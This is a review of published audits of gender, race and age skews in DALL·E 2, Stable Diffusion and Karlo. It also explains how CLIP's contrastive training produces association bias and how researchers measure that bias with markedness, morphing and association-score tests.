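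In February 2022, OpenAI also invited 23 external researchers to find flaws in the model, Vox reported. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI initially gave only about 400 people access. By May 18, users had made over 3 million images, and the company planned to admit up to 1,000 more people a week, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). Access was still too limited for most independent researchers to run a large audit, and OpenAI changed the system before any of the audits described below took place.

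### The July 2022 change

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced its correction for neutral prompts. It said the correction was meant to reflect "the diversity of the world's population", whereas most auditors use US labor statistics as their baseline. OpenAI did not explain how the technique worked.

OpenAI's only figure is that users were 12 times more likely to call the images diverse after the change, which is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the figure compares two percentages, at most about 8 percent of users could have called the images diverse before the change, because 12 times any larger share would exceed 100 percent. The share afterward could have been anything from a few percent to nearly all users. The figure also measures users' impressions, which may differ from the actual share of each group in the images.

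*A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how the technology writer Andy Baio worked out the method on the day of the announcement. He gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", so that if the system added a word to the end, the model would try to paint that word on the sign. The images showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "female", "black", "Asian" and "Africa". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding words for gender or race to some prompts, but not all. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms linked to AI, also lists a report that researchers noticed the system seemed to be adding "black" and "female".

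The change therefore altered the prompts and left the model as it was. Its effect on an audit is easy to write down. Let m be the share of women the model draws from the unaltered prompt, and a the share of prompts to which the system adds a word for a woman. If the model always follows the added word, the share of women in the output is:

observed share = a + (1 − a) m

If the model alone draws women in 5 percent of images (m) and the system adds "female" to 10 percent of prompts (a), an auditor will count 14.5 percent women. The auditor can't calculate m without knowing a, which OpenAI never published. But a can't be larger than the observed share, because m can't be negative. This limit helps show which version of the system the later audits tested.

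### Women and men by occupation

Luccioni and colleagues released the first version of their audit, the largest of DALL·E 2, in March 2023. They wrote 3,150 prompts by using 150 occupations both alone and with each of 20 adjectives, such as "stubborn" and "compassionate", that earlier research on job advertisements had classed as masculine or feminine. DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2 each generated ten images per prompt. The full collection, which also included images from identity prompts, contained 96,540 images.

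In the final version of their paper, which covers 146 of the occupations, Luccioni and colleagues counted gendered words in automatic captions of the images. Women accounted for 20 percent of the gendered captions for DALL·E 2, 33 percent for Stable Diffusion 2 and 38 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with an average of 47 percent in US labor statistics for these occupations. Across the three generators, women were most underrepresented among clerks, data entry keyers and real estate brokers, with shares more than 50 percentage points below the labor statistics. The generators overrepresented women among singers, cleaners and dispatchers.

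Their comparison of image regions, which avoids labeling individual people, shows how the gap varies with the occupation. The table gives the percentage of images in regions associated with the word "woman":

| Occupations, by women's share of the workforce | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
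| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew women at close to their share of the workforce in the occupations with the lowest and highest shares of women, but drew too few in the occupations between. DALL·E 2 drew too few women in every group, including the occupations in which women hold 87 percent of the jobs. If it had only exaggerated occupational stereotypes, it would have drawn too many women in those occupations. The figures suggest that DALL·E 2 both draws few women overall and concentrates those it does draw in occupations where most workers are women.

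In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, a smaller audit at Microsoft, Naik and Nushi (2023) collected 50 images of people per prompt from DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1. Three crowd workers labeled each image, and the researchers used the majority answer. DALL·E 2 drew almost no women as CEOs or computer programmers. It also underrepresented women among technical writers, opticians, bartenders and bus drivers, but overrepresented them, relative to the workforce, among customer service representatives, primary school teachers and telemarketers.

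The share of women in DALL·E 2's images was within 5 percentage points of the labor statistics for only 8 of 43 occupations. Some misses are due to chance. Even a generator that matched the workforce perfectly would land within 5 points only about half the time in a sample of 50, for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men. But 8 of 43 is still far fewer than chance alone would explain.

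Naik and Nushi also found a correlation of 0.84 between the share of women in DALL·E 2's images of an occupation and in its workforce, and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. Correlations this high mean that the generators rank occupations in roughly the right order, but they could still greatly exaggerate the imbalance within each one. If occupations were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent women, a generator that drew only men for majority-male occupations and only women for the rest would also have a correlation of 0.87 with the workforce.

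#### Karlo, an open model of the same design

*DALL-Eval* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022) never tested DALL·E 2, which was not yet public when the work began, but the 2023 version includes Karlo, the closest open substitute. Kakao Brain's *Karlo-v1.0.alpha on COYO-100M and CC15M* describes Karlo as a model based on unCLIP, the design of DALL·E 2, and trained on 115 million image-text pairs. Researchers can run Karlo themselves, so they know that no hidden words are added to the prompt. But its training data differs from DALL·E 2's, so a result for Karlo mainly shows what this design can produce.

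Cho and colleagues paired each of 83 professions with "a person", "a man" and "a woman", and also used the three terms alone, for a total of 252 prompts. They generated nine images per prompt and scored gender from −1 (all men) to +1 (all women). For the prompts with "a person", the average was −0.22 (about 39 percent women) for Karlo, −0.42 (about 29 percent) for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and −0.25 (about 38 percent) for minDALL-E, an open imitation of OpenAI's first DALL-E.

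Karlo's average is the least skewed of the three only because the professions it drew as male and those it drew as female partly cancel out. Cho and colleagues also measured how far each profession was from an even split. By this measure, the typical profession was about 85 percent one gender for Karlo, 86 percent for Stable Diffusion and 70 percent for minDALL-E. In their published results for each profession, Karlo drew nine men and no women for 22 of the 83 professions, including engineer, executive and surgeon, and nine women and no men for 11, including nurse, flight attendant and receptionist.

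Some results went against the stereotype. Seven of Karlo's nine scientists and seven of its nine managers were women, while only three of its nine doctors were. Nine images are too few to estimate these shares precisely. Even when all nine people are men, the true share of men could plausibly be as low as 70 percent. The overall pattern across 83 professions is much more reliable than the result for any one of them.

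### Race and skin tone

In Naik and Nushi's audit, at least 70 percent of the people each generator drew for the prompt "person" were white. None of DALL·E 2's 50 images for that prompt showed anyone whom the labelers saw as East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern. DALL·E 2 drew no Black people for 72 percent of the occupations tested, compared with 37 percent for Stable Diffusion.

DALL·E 2 overrepresented white people in some occupations but underrepresented them among childcare workers, announcers, nurses and housekeepers, with shortfalls of more than 50 percent relative to labor statistics. Three of these four are care or service occupations, so part of the racial skew may follow the perceived status of the job, though that would not explain the result for announcers.

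Luccioni and colleagues repeated their comparison with the workforce for regions associated with the word "Black". They again sorted the occupations into fifths, this time by the share of Black workers:

| Occupations, by Black workers' share of the workforce | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Second fifth | 7.1 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
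| Middle fifth | 10.5 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| Fourth fifth | 14.4 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Highest fifth | 22.1 | 16.8 | 16.1 | 4.5 |

In images from both versions of Stable Diffusion, the share of Black people roughly followed their share of the workforce in each occupation, although it fell short where the share of Black workers was highest. In DALL·E 2's images, it stayed between 3 and 6 percent across occupations, which looks more like general underrepresentation than association bias. DALL·E 2's gender results did include a strong association bias, since they depended heavily on the occupation.

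The percentages depend on how the regions are drawn. In the first version of the audit, which used 12 regions instead of 24, only 0.5 percent of DALL·E 2's occupation images fell in the two regions most associated with Black people. The later version counts any region where "Black" is among the four most common ethnicity terms, including one where "Southeast Asian" is more common. The table may therefore overstate the share of Black people in DALL·E 2's images.

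Cho and colleagues reached a different conclusion about skin tone. On the ten-point Monk scale, the average for each of the three generators they tested was between 5.1 and 5.2 and barely changed from one profession to another. Very light and very dark skin were both rare. These generators may not associate skin tone with occupation, or the measurement may be too coarse to show that they do. If the automatic method pulls uncertain cases toward the middle of the scale, it will hide differences at the ends. In other audits of Stable Diffusion, human labelers saw mostly light-skinned people.

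### Age, personality and combinations of traits

*A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) used prompts that described personality and social standing instead of work. The researchers drew on a theory from social psychology that sorts stereotypes along three dimensions: agency (powerful or powerless, wealthy or poor), beliefs (modern or traditional) and communion (friendly or unfriendly, trustworthy or untrustworthy). They wrote prompts such as "portrait of a threatening person" for 32 adjectives and generated 12 images for each, plus 24 of "a person" with no adjective. Each of DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 408 images, all from October 2022. The researchers labeled the images themselves.

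The hypothesis was that the generators would follow stereotypes documented in surveys of North Americans, so that "powerful" would produce more men and lighter skin, and "threatening" more men and darker skin. DALL·E 2 produced more men than women on all three dimensions, but the gender balance did not differ significantly between the two ends of any dimension. The one significant difference in skin color contradicted the hypothesis. Adjectives such as "untrustworthy", "threatening" and "unpleasant" produced lighter-skinned people than their opposites did.

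The July change may not explain this reversal by having offset a stereotype, because Stable Diffusion had no such correction and also produced lighter-skinned people for "threatening" and "dishonest". Fraser and colleagues suggest that people may leave what they consider normal out of their captions, so the training data may not contain some stereotypes in the form that surveys find them.

All three generators showed the same stereotype. "Poor" produced mostly darker-skinned men, and "traditional" tended to produce darker-skinned women, who were otherwise rare. Because there were only 12 images per adjective, the agreement among the generators is better evidence than any one generator's result.

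Luccioni and colleagues found an even more extreme result for occupations in the first version of their audit, where 74 percent of DALL·E 2's images fell in one region. The identity prompts in that region mostly contained "White" or "Caucasian" and either "man" or no gender. For "CEO" and "director" the figure was over 97 percent. The region most associated with Black women received 0.1 percent of DALL·E 2's images, compared with 3.9 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4.7 percent for Stable Diffusion 2. Counting only gender or only race would not reveal how rare this combination is.

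DALL·E 2 was nonetheless able to draw a wide range of people. Luccioni and colleagues measured diversity as the entropy of the images' distribution over the regions. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common regions that would be just as diverse:

| | Identity prompts | Occupation prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 10.8 | 3.6 |
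| DALL·E 2 | 10.2 | 2.6 |

DALL·E 2's skew appears mostly when prompts don't specify gender or ethnicity. With such prompts, it was the least diverse of the three generators, and it also came last when the team used other embeddings or numbers of regions. When prompts named a gender and ethnicity, the three were about equally diverse.

The generators did not always follow prompts that specified gender or race. Naik and Nushi found that about 5 percent of DALL·E 2's images for "male childcare worker" showed women, and at least 9 percent for "black mail carrier" showed white people. Stable Diffusion was less reliable, with 60 percent of its images for "a male administrative assistant" showing women.

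Adjectives also shifted the output. When Luccioni and colleagues added "compassionate" to the occupations, 54 percent of the images from the three generators fell in regions associated with men, compared with 78 percent for "intellectual". In Naik and Nushi's tests, DALL·E 2 drew only men for "intelligent", "rational" and "decisive", and at least as many women as men for "sensitive", "affectionate" and "warm". It most often drew Black people for "ambitious" and "determined", so not every favorable trait was associated with white people.

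Age received less attention, but the skew was similar in size. In Naik and Nushi's audit, 76 percent of the people DALL·E 2 drew for "person" appeared to be between 18 and 40. At least 96 percent of its nurses, receptionists and electricians were in that age group, while at least 78 percent of its CEOs appeared to be between 40 and 60. Fraser and colleagues found that favorable adjectives from each of the three dimensions made DALL·E 2's people younger, although surveys associate older people with more agency and communion.

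In *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) examined stereotypes that counting faces can miss. They used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each prompt, beginning each prompt with "a photo of the face of". "A person cleaning" produced only faces with stereotypically feminine features, and "a terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards. White men made up a larger share of the generated software developers than of those in labor statistics. Even "a white poor person" produced faces with darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes.

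Bianchi and colleagues' evidence on DALL·E 2 consists of examples, and they did not report how often such results occurred. "An African man standing next to a house" produced a more run-down house than the same prompt with "American". A prompt for a disabled woman leading a meeting produced a visibly disabled person attending one. Adding words for race or gender would not fix either image, because the prompt already named the group and the stereotype was in the house or the woman's role.

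### Which system each audit tested

Only OpenAI's own examples came from DALL·E 2 before the July change. The quantitative audits came later or used other models:

| Source | DALL·E 2 images | Timing | System tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "Risks and Limitations" | Examples | April 2022, before the change | The preview model |
| Cho and colleagues | None | Does not apply | Open models, including Karlo |
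| Fraser and colleagues | 408 | October 2022, after the change | The service, probably with added words |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Examples | After the change | The service with OpenAI's safeguards |
| Luccioni and colleagues | About 32,000 | Early 2023, after the change | The API, with unknown changes to prompts |
| Naik and Nushi | 50 per neutral prompt | Published August 2023, probably after the change | The API, with unknown changes to prompts |

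Added words would have made the people in the images more varied, so the later audits may understate the model's own skew, though probably only slightly for the two that used the API. For the most male-dominated fifth of occupations, Luccioni and colleagues found only 1.4 percent of DALL·E 2's images in regions associated with women. By the formula above, the system can't have added a word for a woman to more than about 1.4 percent of those prompts, unless the model ignored the word or many of the images of women fell outside those regions. The model is unlikely to have ignored the word, because DALL·E 2 usually followed explicit requests for a gender.

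The figures for Black people support the same conclusion. If added words had produced a Black person in just 5 percent of the images, a set of 50 images would contain no Black people about 8 percent of the time. Naik and Nushi found no Black people in the images for 72 percent of occupations.

Fraser and colleagues found that DALL·E 2 had the most even mix of skin colors of the three generators they tested, which they connected with OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias. Luccioni and colleagues, however, found it the least diverse of their three. The simplest explanation is that Fraser and colleagues tested the corrected service, while requests through the API received little or no correction. Their prompts also contained the word "person", which might have triggered the correction more reliably than the name of an occupation. But Naik and Nushi also used "person" and found mostly white people.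 OpenAI has not published enough to settle the question.

If this explanation is right, the API audits come close to measuring the model itself, so their results are more useful for finding the cause of the skew. Fraser and colleagues' results better reflect what users of the service saw. Even in those results, DALL·E 2 generated more men than women, so the correction had not produced equal numbers.

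Comparisons between generators depend on how the prompts are worded. Naik and Nushi used "a portrait of" for DALL·E 2 and "a photo of" for Stable Diffusion, because each phrase produced better faces in that generator. Fraser and colleagues added the name of a color film to the prompts for the two generators they compared with DALL·E 2. Of the three audits that measured DALL·E 2 against other generators, only Luccioni and colleagues' audit gave every generator the same words, so its ranking of DALL·E 2 is the most reliable.

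### Is "bias" the right word?

Offert and Phan object to calling these results bias. They argue that the model portrays "with devastating accuracy" the whiteness that has historically dominated Western visual culture, whereas "bias" implies a statistical error. For them, whiteness is the problem, and treating it as a technical fault lets companies apply quick fixes. Baio's experiment supports part of this argument, since OpenAI changed the prompts but left the model's defaults in place.

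Offert and Phan's claim of accuracy is harder to assess. The gaps between DALL·E 2's images and labor statistics can't refute it, because the claim concerns pictures, not workers. The share of women in the generator's images could be 27 percentage points below their share of the workforce and still match the images it learned from. The gaps do rule out the simpler defense that the generator shows the world as it is.

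Image search roughly indicates what pictures on the web show. Naik and Nushi cite earlier research in which women made up about 45 percent of the image search results for an occupation that was 50 percent women. They concluded that generators had more severe skews than image search. This is evidence against the idea that DALL·E 2 reproduces visual culture accurately, at least for gender. But search engines choose which pictures to show first, so their results may be more balanced than the web as a whole or the historical images that Offert and Phan have in mind.

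DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion both learned from huge collections of captioned web images, but their skews differ. When asked for "a person", both drew at least 70 percent white people, but they had opposite gender skews. In Naik and Nushi's audit, 70 percent of DALL·E 2's people were men and 66 percent of Stable Diffusion's were women, and Fraser and colleagues found the same contrast. DALL·E 2 also left Black people out of nearly twice as many occupations as Stable Diffusion did. These differences are hard to explain if both generators simply reproduced the same visual culture, so the choice of training images, the filters or the models themselves must have changed what each took from the web.

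Offert and Phan's argument therefore explains why both generators draw mostly white people more convincingly than it explains how large the skew is. It is also difficult to test with these audits, because it can explain opposite results. One can say that DALL·E 2 reproduces a racial hierarchy if it draws few white housekeepers, and that whiteness is its default if it draws light-skinned people for "threatening". Checking whether the model is accurate in their sense would require counting the people in its training images, which OpenAI has not released.

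## How to test CLIP itself for demographic bias

Audits of finished images can't show which part of a generator caused a skew. To test CLIP alone, researchers use it to embed photographs of real people and short texts. They then compute the cosine similarity between each photograph and each text, and check whether a text such as "a photo of a doctor" scores higher with photographs of one group than with those of another. To interpret a difference, they need to know what the scores would be if training had worked perfectly.

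### What the contrastive loss should learn

Three years before CLIP, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, derived the ideal score for this kind of loss. Take a caption y and a batch of N images. One image belongs to the caption, and the others are random draws from the dataset. For someone who knew the true frequencies in the data, Bayes' rule would give the probability that image i is the right one:

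P(image i is the match) = r(xᵢ, y) / Σⱼ r(xⱼ, y), where r(x, y) = P(x | y) / P(x)

CLIP's loss contains a fraction of the same form, with exp(s/τ) in place of r. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so the best possible score satisfies:

s(x, y) / τ = log [ P(x, y) / ( P(x) P(y) ) ] + constant

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information. It is positive when an image and a text occur together more often than chance would predict, zero when they are unrelated, and negative when they occur together less often. The number of wrong images in the batch does not affect it. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same optimum holds for CLIP's full loss, which also matches each image to the captions.

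Dividing by P(x) removes the effect of how common an image is. Suppose 60 percent of the people in the data are men, and 70 percent of the people in images captioned "doctor" are men. If gender is the only thing that matters about an image, and we leave out the constant, the ideal scores for "doctor" are:

men: log(0.70 / 0.60) = +0.15

women: log(0.30 / 0.40) = −0.29

Now suppose that only 60 percent of the "doctor" images show men. Both scores are then log 1, or zero. CLIP would not associate "doctor" with either gender, but a generator that copied its training data would still show men in 60 percent of its "doctor" images. Likewise, a group that makes up 2 percent of all people and 2 percent of doctors has a score of zero, however few pictures show it. An ideal CLIP would therefore learn association bias but not underrepresentation, so a generator could still be skewed even if its CLIP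 model passes a bias test.

The scores can favor the minority. If 55 percent of the "doctor" images showed men, women would score higher (+0.12 against −0.09), because they would be more common among doctors than among people in general. A system that searched for the highest-scoring picture would then draw a woman every time, even though most of the doctors in the data are men. If 70 percent of the images showed men, the system would draw a man every time.

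Newer contrastive models share this property even if they don't compare whole batches. Google's SigLIP classifies each image-text pair separately as matched or mismatched. With N − 1 mismatched pairs for every matched one, the ideal log-odds that a pair is matched equal the pointwise mutual information minus log(N − 1), so group size also cancels out.

### Where real models miss the optimum

Uesaka and colleagues give two reasons why trained encoders miss this ideal. Training may stop at a solution that isn't the best, and the cosine similarity of two single points can't represent every pattern of matches. "A photo of dogs" has only one embedding, but it fits countless pictures, including those captioned "a photo of poodles". The single embedding of "doctor" must likewise be close to pictures of very different people. If the encoders can't fit all of these pictures equally well, fitting the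 common ones reduces the loss most. Rarity can therefore affect a real model's scores even though it cancels out in theory.

Limited data adds random errors. Suppose a group makes up 1 percent of people and 1 percent of doctors, and the dataset contains 200 images of doctors. On average, two images will show someone from the group, but there is a 13 percent chance that none will and a 14 percent chance that at least four will. A model that fit such data closely would learn a false association, negative in the first case and positive in the second. Proportional errors this large would be very unlikely for a group that makes up half the population.

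Mismatched captions weaken associations. If 20 percent of images carried a random caption from another image, the scores in the example with 70 percent men would shrink from +0.15 and −0.29 to +0.13 and −0.22. But caption errors and the choice of what to mention are rarely random.

### What captions leave out

People are more likely to mention someone's gender or race in a caption when it differs from what they expect. Suppose again that 70 of 100 pictured doctors are men. If the captions call half of the 30 women "female doctor" but never call anyone "male doctor", the plain word "doctor" appears with 70 men and 15 women. Men's share of the pictures captioned with the plain word rises from 70 to 82 percent, and the ideal scores move to +0.32 for men and −0.82 for women, although the pictures haven't changed. The scores will change less if the text encoder also learns about "doctor" from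 the captions with "female doctor".

Linguists call the form used by default "unmarked" and the more specific form "marked", as with "lion" and "lioness". Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP has similar defaults for people. They used 86,744 photographs from FairFace, a dataset of faces with roughly equal numbers from seven perceived racial groups. For each photograph, they compared "a photo of a person" with seven texts that named a race, such as "a photo of a Black person", and counted how often the plain text scored highest:

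| Perceived race | Plain text scored highest |
|---|---|
| White | 47.9% |
| Middle Eastern | just under 17% |
| Black, Latino or Hispanic | 5.0% or less |
| East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian | less than 1.5% |

When the alternatives named a gender instead, CLIP matched 26.7 percent of men and 15.2 percent of women to the plain text. When they named an age range, it matched more than half of people in their thirties and forties to the plain text, but less than 1 percent of children under 10 and 6.7 percent of people over 70. CLIP's default person is therefore more often white, male and middle-aged. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the race test on three datasets, and the plain text scored higher than "a photo of a white person" for 51, 54 and 33 percent of the white faces.

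These results don't measure caption omission directly, because the size of a group also affects them. Take an invented dataset in which 80 percent of people belong to a majority and 20 percent to a minority. The table gives the ideal scores when captions name both groups equally often, and when they name 2 percent of the majority but 50 percent of the minority:

| Naming in captions | Person shown | Score for "person" | Score for the group's name | Lead of the name |
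|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Majority | 0 | +0.22 | 0.22 |
| Equal | Minority | 0 | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| Selective | Majority | +0.10 | +0.22 | 0.12 |
| Selective | Minority | −0.57 | +1.61 | 2.18 |

Even with equal naming, the majority's name has only a small lead over "person", because it rules out few pictures. Selective naming cuts that lead almost in half and increases the lead of the minority's name. Small errors could then make "person" rank first for many majority faces. A perfectly trained model would still rank the group's name first for every face, so CLIP must also have learned the word "white" imperfectly.

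Radford and colleagues found evidence that the problem is in how CLIP matches words to pictures. When CLIP labeled faces by comparing them with texts, it got the race right for 58.3 percent of white people and 91.3 percent of everyone else. They also trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image embeddings, without using the text encoder, and it was right for 93.4 percent of white people and 92.8 percent of everyone else. The image embeddings therefore distinguish white faces about as well as others, but the word "white" is a poor match for them. We would expect this if captions seldom used the word to describe people.

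*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) found that, in one test, CLIP matched images to their captions more often when the people shown had darker skin. Crowd workers labeled the people in part of Google's Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million web images with alt-text. CLIP then had to find the right caption for each of 4,614 images among all the captions of those images. The right caption was among the top five for 54.1 percent of images of people with darker skin and 50.6 percent of those with lighter skin. Caption omission might explain this difference too. Garcia and colleagues suggest that captions mention darker skin tones more often, which would make those captions easier to match. But the darker-skinned group had only 318 images, so the difference could be due to chance.

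Their differences by age were much larger. CLIP put the right caption first for 44.0 percent of images of babies and children but only 27.3 percent of images of adults, although adults were far more common. Garcia and colleagues concluded that more samples don't ensure better matching. This is consistent with the theory that a group's size cancels out, but it is weak evidence, because there are also more captions similar to an adult's, which makes the right one harder to pick out.

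#### How closely a group clusters

Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how similar CLIP's embeddings are within each group, without using any text. Self-similarity is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of different images in a group:

self-similarity(G) = mean of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i ≠ j in G

The similarity of CLIP's embeddings within a demographic group is higher when they vary less, possibly because they depend more on what the group's members have in common. It was 0.573 for white people and between 0.589 and 0.626 for the other racial groups. For men it was 0.566, and for women 0.592. The gap between men and women widened with age, from 0.036 for people in their forties to 0.071 for those over 70.

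In language models, names that occur rarely in the training text also have more self-similar representations. Underrepresentation could therefore affect how CLIP arranges images even where it doesn't change the ideal score, but these figures don't establish that. The highest value for any age group, 0.692, was for children under three, who may look more alike in photographs than adults do.

### Morphing one face into another

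Photographs of different people differ in many ways besides race, so *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI* (2022) used faces that change gradually. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan used an image generator to blend pairs of portraits into series of images. The portraits came from the Chicago Face Database, which contains standardized photographs of 597 American volunteers and their self-identified race. Each series started with a Black, Asian or Latino person and ended with a white person of the same gender, in 20 steps of 5 percent. The researchers made 1,000 series for each combination of race and gender.

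They were testing for hypodescent, also called the one-drop rule, by which people assign someone of mixed ancestry to the minority group. For each image, they compared the text for the minority group with "a photo of a White person". The table shows how often the minority text scored higher at the midpoint, where the two faces contributed equally:

| Series | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and white | 89.1% | 47.2% |
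| Latino and white | 75.8% | 45.2% |
| Black and white | 69.7% | 53.8% |

The effect is strong in all three series of women, but absent in two of the series of men and small in the third. In earlier experiments, human viewers applied the rule more strongly to men. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that CLIP may respond more to women's physical features, because captions describe women's appearance more often, or that women of color may be underrepresented in its training data. They did not test either explanation.

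The scores behind these percentages show that the default matters here too. In the series of Black and white men, the average similarity to "a photo of a White person" hardly changed from the Black end to the white end, and was almost the same as the similarity to "a photo of a person". The similarity to "a photo of a Black person" fell steadily. Whether an image matched the "White" or "Black" text better therefore depended mostly on how far its similarity to the "Black" text had fallen. CLIP could produce this result without having learned a rule about mixed ancestry. It might simply have learned the word "white" poorly, though that would not explain the difference between women and men.

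Across all the series, scores for "person" correlated at 0.60 to 0.82 with scores for "White" and at 0.11 to 0.40 with scores for the other group. *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) found that CLIP equates being American with being white.

### How the choice of labels changes the result

CLIP can sort pictures into any classes a user writes down, so the list of classes can itself cause harm. OpenAI tested this in a study by Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), *Evaluating CLIP*. They gave CLIP faces from FairFace and 14 labels that combined a race with a gender. They then added "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". None of these seven labels was ever correct. The table shows the percentage of faces to which CLIP assigned one of them:

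| Perceived race | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave Black people a non-human label nearly twice as often as any other group. White and Indian people received crime-related labels most often, which doesn't fit the familiar stereotype. For white people, this is probably because "white" is a weak match for their faces, so a wrong label can outscore it more easily. That doesn't explain the result for Indian people, whose race CLIP almost always named in the markedness test. CLIP also gave crime-related labels to 16.5 percent of men and 9.8 percent of women.

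Age had an even larger effect. CLIP gave 35.0 percent of children aged 3 to 9 a crime-related or non-human label. When Agarwal and colleagues added the class "child", the figure fell to 4.3 percent. It fell from 29.5 to 14.7 percent for people aged 10 to 19, but only from 16.3 to 15.0 percent for those in their twenties. The model was the same in both tests, but without "child", it had to choose from labels that didn't describe the most obvious feature of the children's pictures.

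The percentages from a CLIP labeling test depend on both the set of labels and the threshold, which is the minimum probability for accepting a label. In a test with photographs of members of the US Congress, a threshold of 0.5 percent led CLIP to attach "nanny" and "housekeeper" to women and "prisoner" and "mobster" to men. With a higher threshold, the most common labels for both genders included "lawmaker" and "legislator".

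### The association score

A score that uses one text at a time avoids this competition between labels. For a text c and a group G, the association score is:

A(c, G) = [ mean cos(c, x) over x in G − mean cos(c, x) over x outside G ] / s

Here s is the standard deviation of cos(c, x) over all the images. A positive score means the text is closer to the group than to everyone else. We divide by s because the raw differences are tiny. In the example with 70 percent male doctors, the ideal scores of men and women differ by 0.44, which at a temperature of 0.01 is a difference of only 0.0044 in cosine similarity. If the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.01, which is in the range that Wolfe and colleagues measured for faces, the association score is 0.44, close to a medium effect by the usual convention.

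The test requires photographs labeled by perceived gender or race, preferably with similar lighting, poses and expressions across groups. The researcher embeds every photograph once, embeds a text such as "a photo of a doctor", and computes the similarities and the score. Shuffling the group labels many times and recomputing the score shows how large a score chance alone would produce. The test is also worth repeating with other wordings and with "a photo of a person". If one group scores higher even with that neutral text, a high score for "doctor" may mostly reflect this general difference rather than an association with doctors.

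The same calculation can compare one image with two sets of words. Wolfe and colleagues used 25 pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", and 25 unpleasant ones, such as "grief" and "disaster". They first checked the method on 900 pictures that people had rated for pleasantness, and the scores correlated with the ratings at 0.77. In the morph series between Black and white people, the closer an image was to the text for "Black", the more CLIP associated it with unpleasant words (a correlation of 0.48 for men and 0.41 for women). For Asian people, the correlation was negative (−0.43 for men and −0.22 for women), and for Latino people it was close to zero.

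#### So-B-IT

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, applied the association score to a list of 374 words called So-B-IT, which covers occupations, crime, religion, appearance and other topics. They tested four CLIP models on FairFace photographs. These are some of the results for OpenCLIP, which learned from LAION data:

| Group | Word | Association score |
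|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | terrorist | 1.05 |
| White | attorney | 0.87 |
| Black | felon | 0.37 |
| Women | bossy | 0.60 |
| Men | ambitious | 0.53 |

Each word in the table is the one that scored highest for its group within a topic, so the table shows the strongest associations rather than typical ones. Some of the other top words are not stereotypes. "Princess" scored 1.09 for women, for example, but a princess is female by definition.

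Hamidieh and colleagues probably go too far when they argue that, since the photographs show just faces, only the model's bias can explain such associations. FairFace pictures come from Flickr, and expressions, hairstyles, headwear and lighting may differ between groups. The standardized portraits in the morphing study rule out more of these explanations, though they cover fewer people.

The team also retrieved the 100 photographs closest to each word and measured how evenly they were spread across the groups. By this measure, gender bias was greatest for occupations, while racial bias was greatest for religion, politics and education. For "homemaker", more than half of the photographs OpenCLIP retrieved showed Indian women, a result that separate tests for race and gender would miss.

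Retrieval makes a bias look larger than the association score does, because it counts only the photographs closest to a word. Suppose a set of 86,744 photographs shows equal numbers of men and women, each group's similarities to the word follow a bell curve of the same width, and the association score is 0.44 toward men. About 80 of the closest 100 photographs would show men. That figure helps predict what an image search will return, but it doesn't describe the average man or woman in the set.

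In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) tested 43 models from three CLIP families. They found biases in all three families that resemble those in people's first impressions of faces. But the amount of each kind of bias varies by model. Of the four models in the So-B-IT study, OpenCLIP had the most gender bias and the least racial bias.

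DebiasCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had modified to reduce gender bias, showed the reverse pattern, with the least gender bias of the four models but the most racial bias. The gap between men and women for words such as "ambitious" and "rich" was smaller than in OpenAI's original CLIP, but mainly among white people. DebiasCLIP also associated white people of both genders more strongly with these words than the original did, and Middle Eastern men more strongly with "terrorist".

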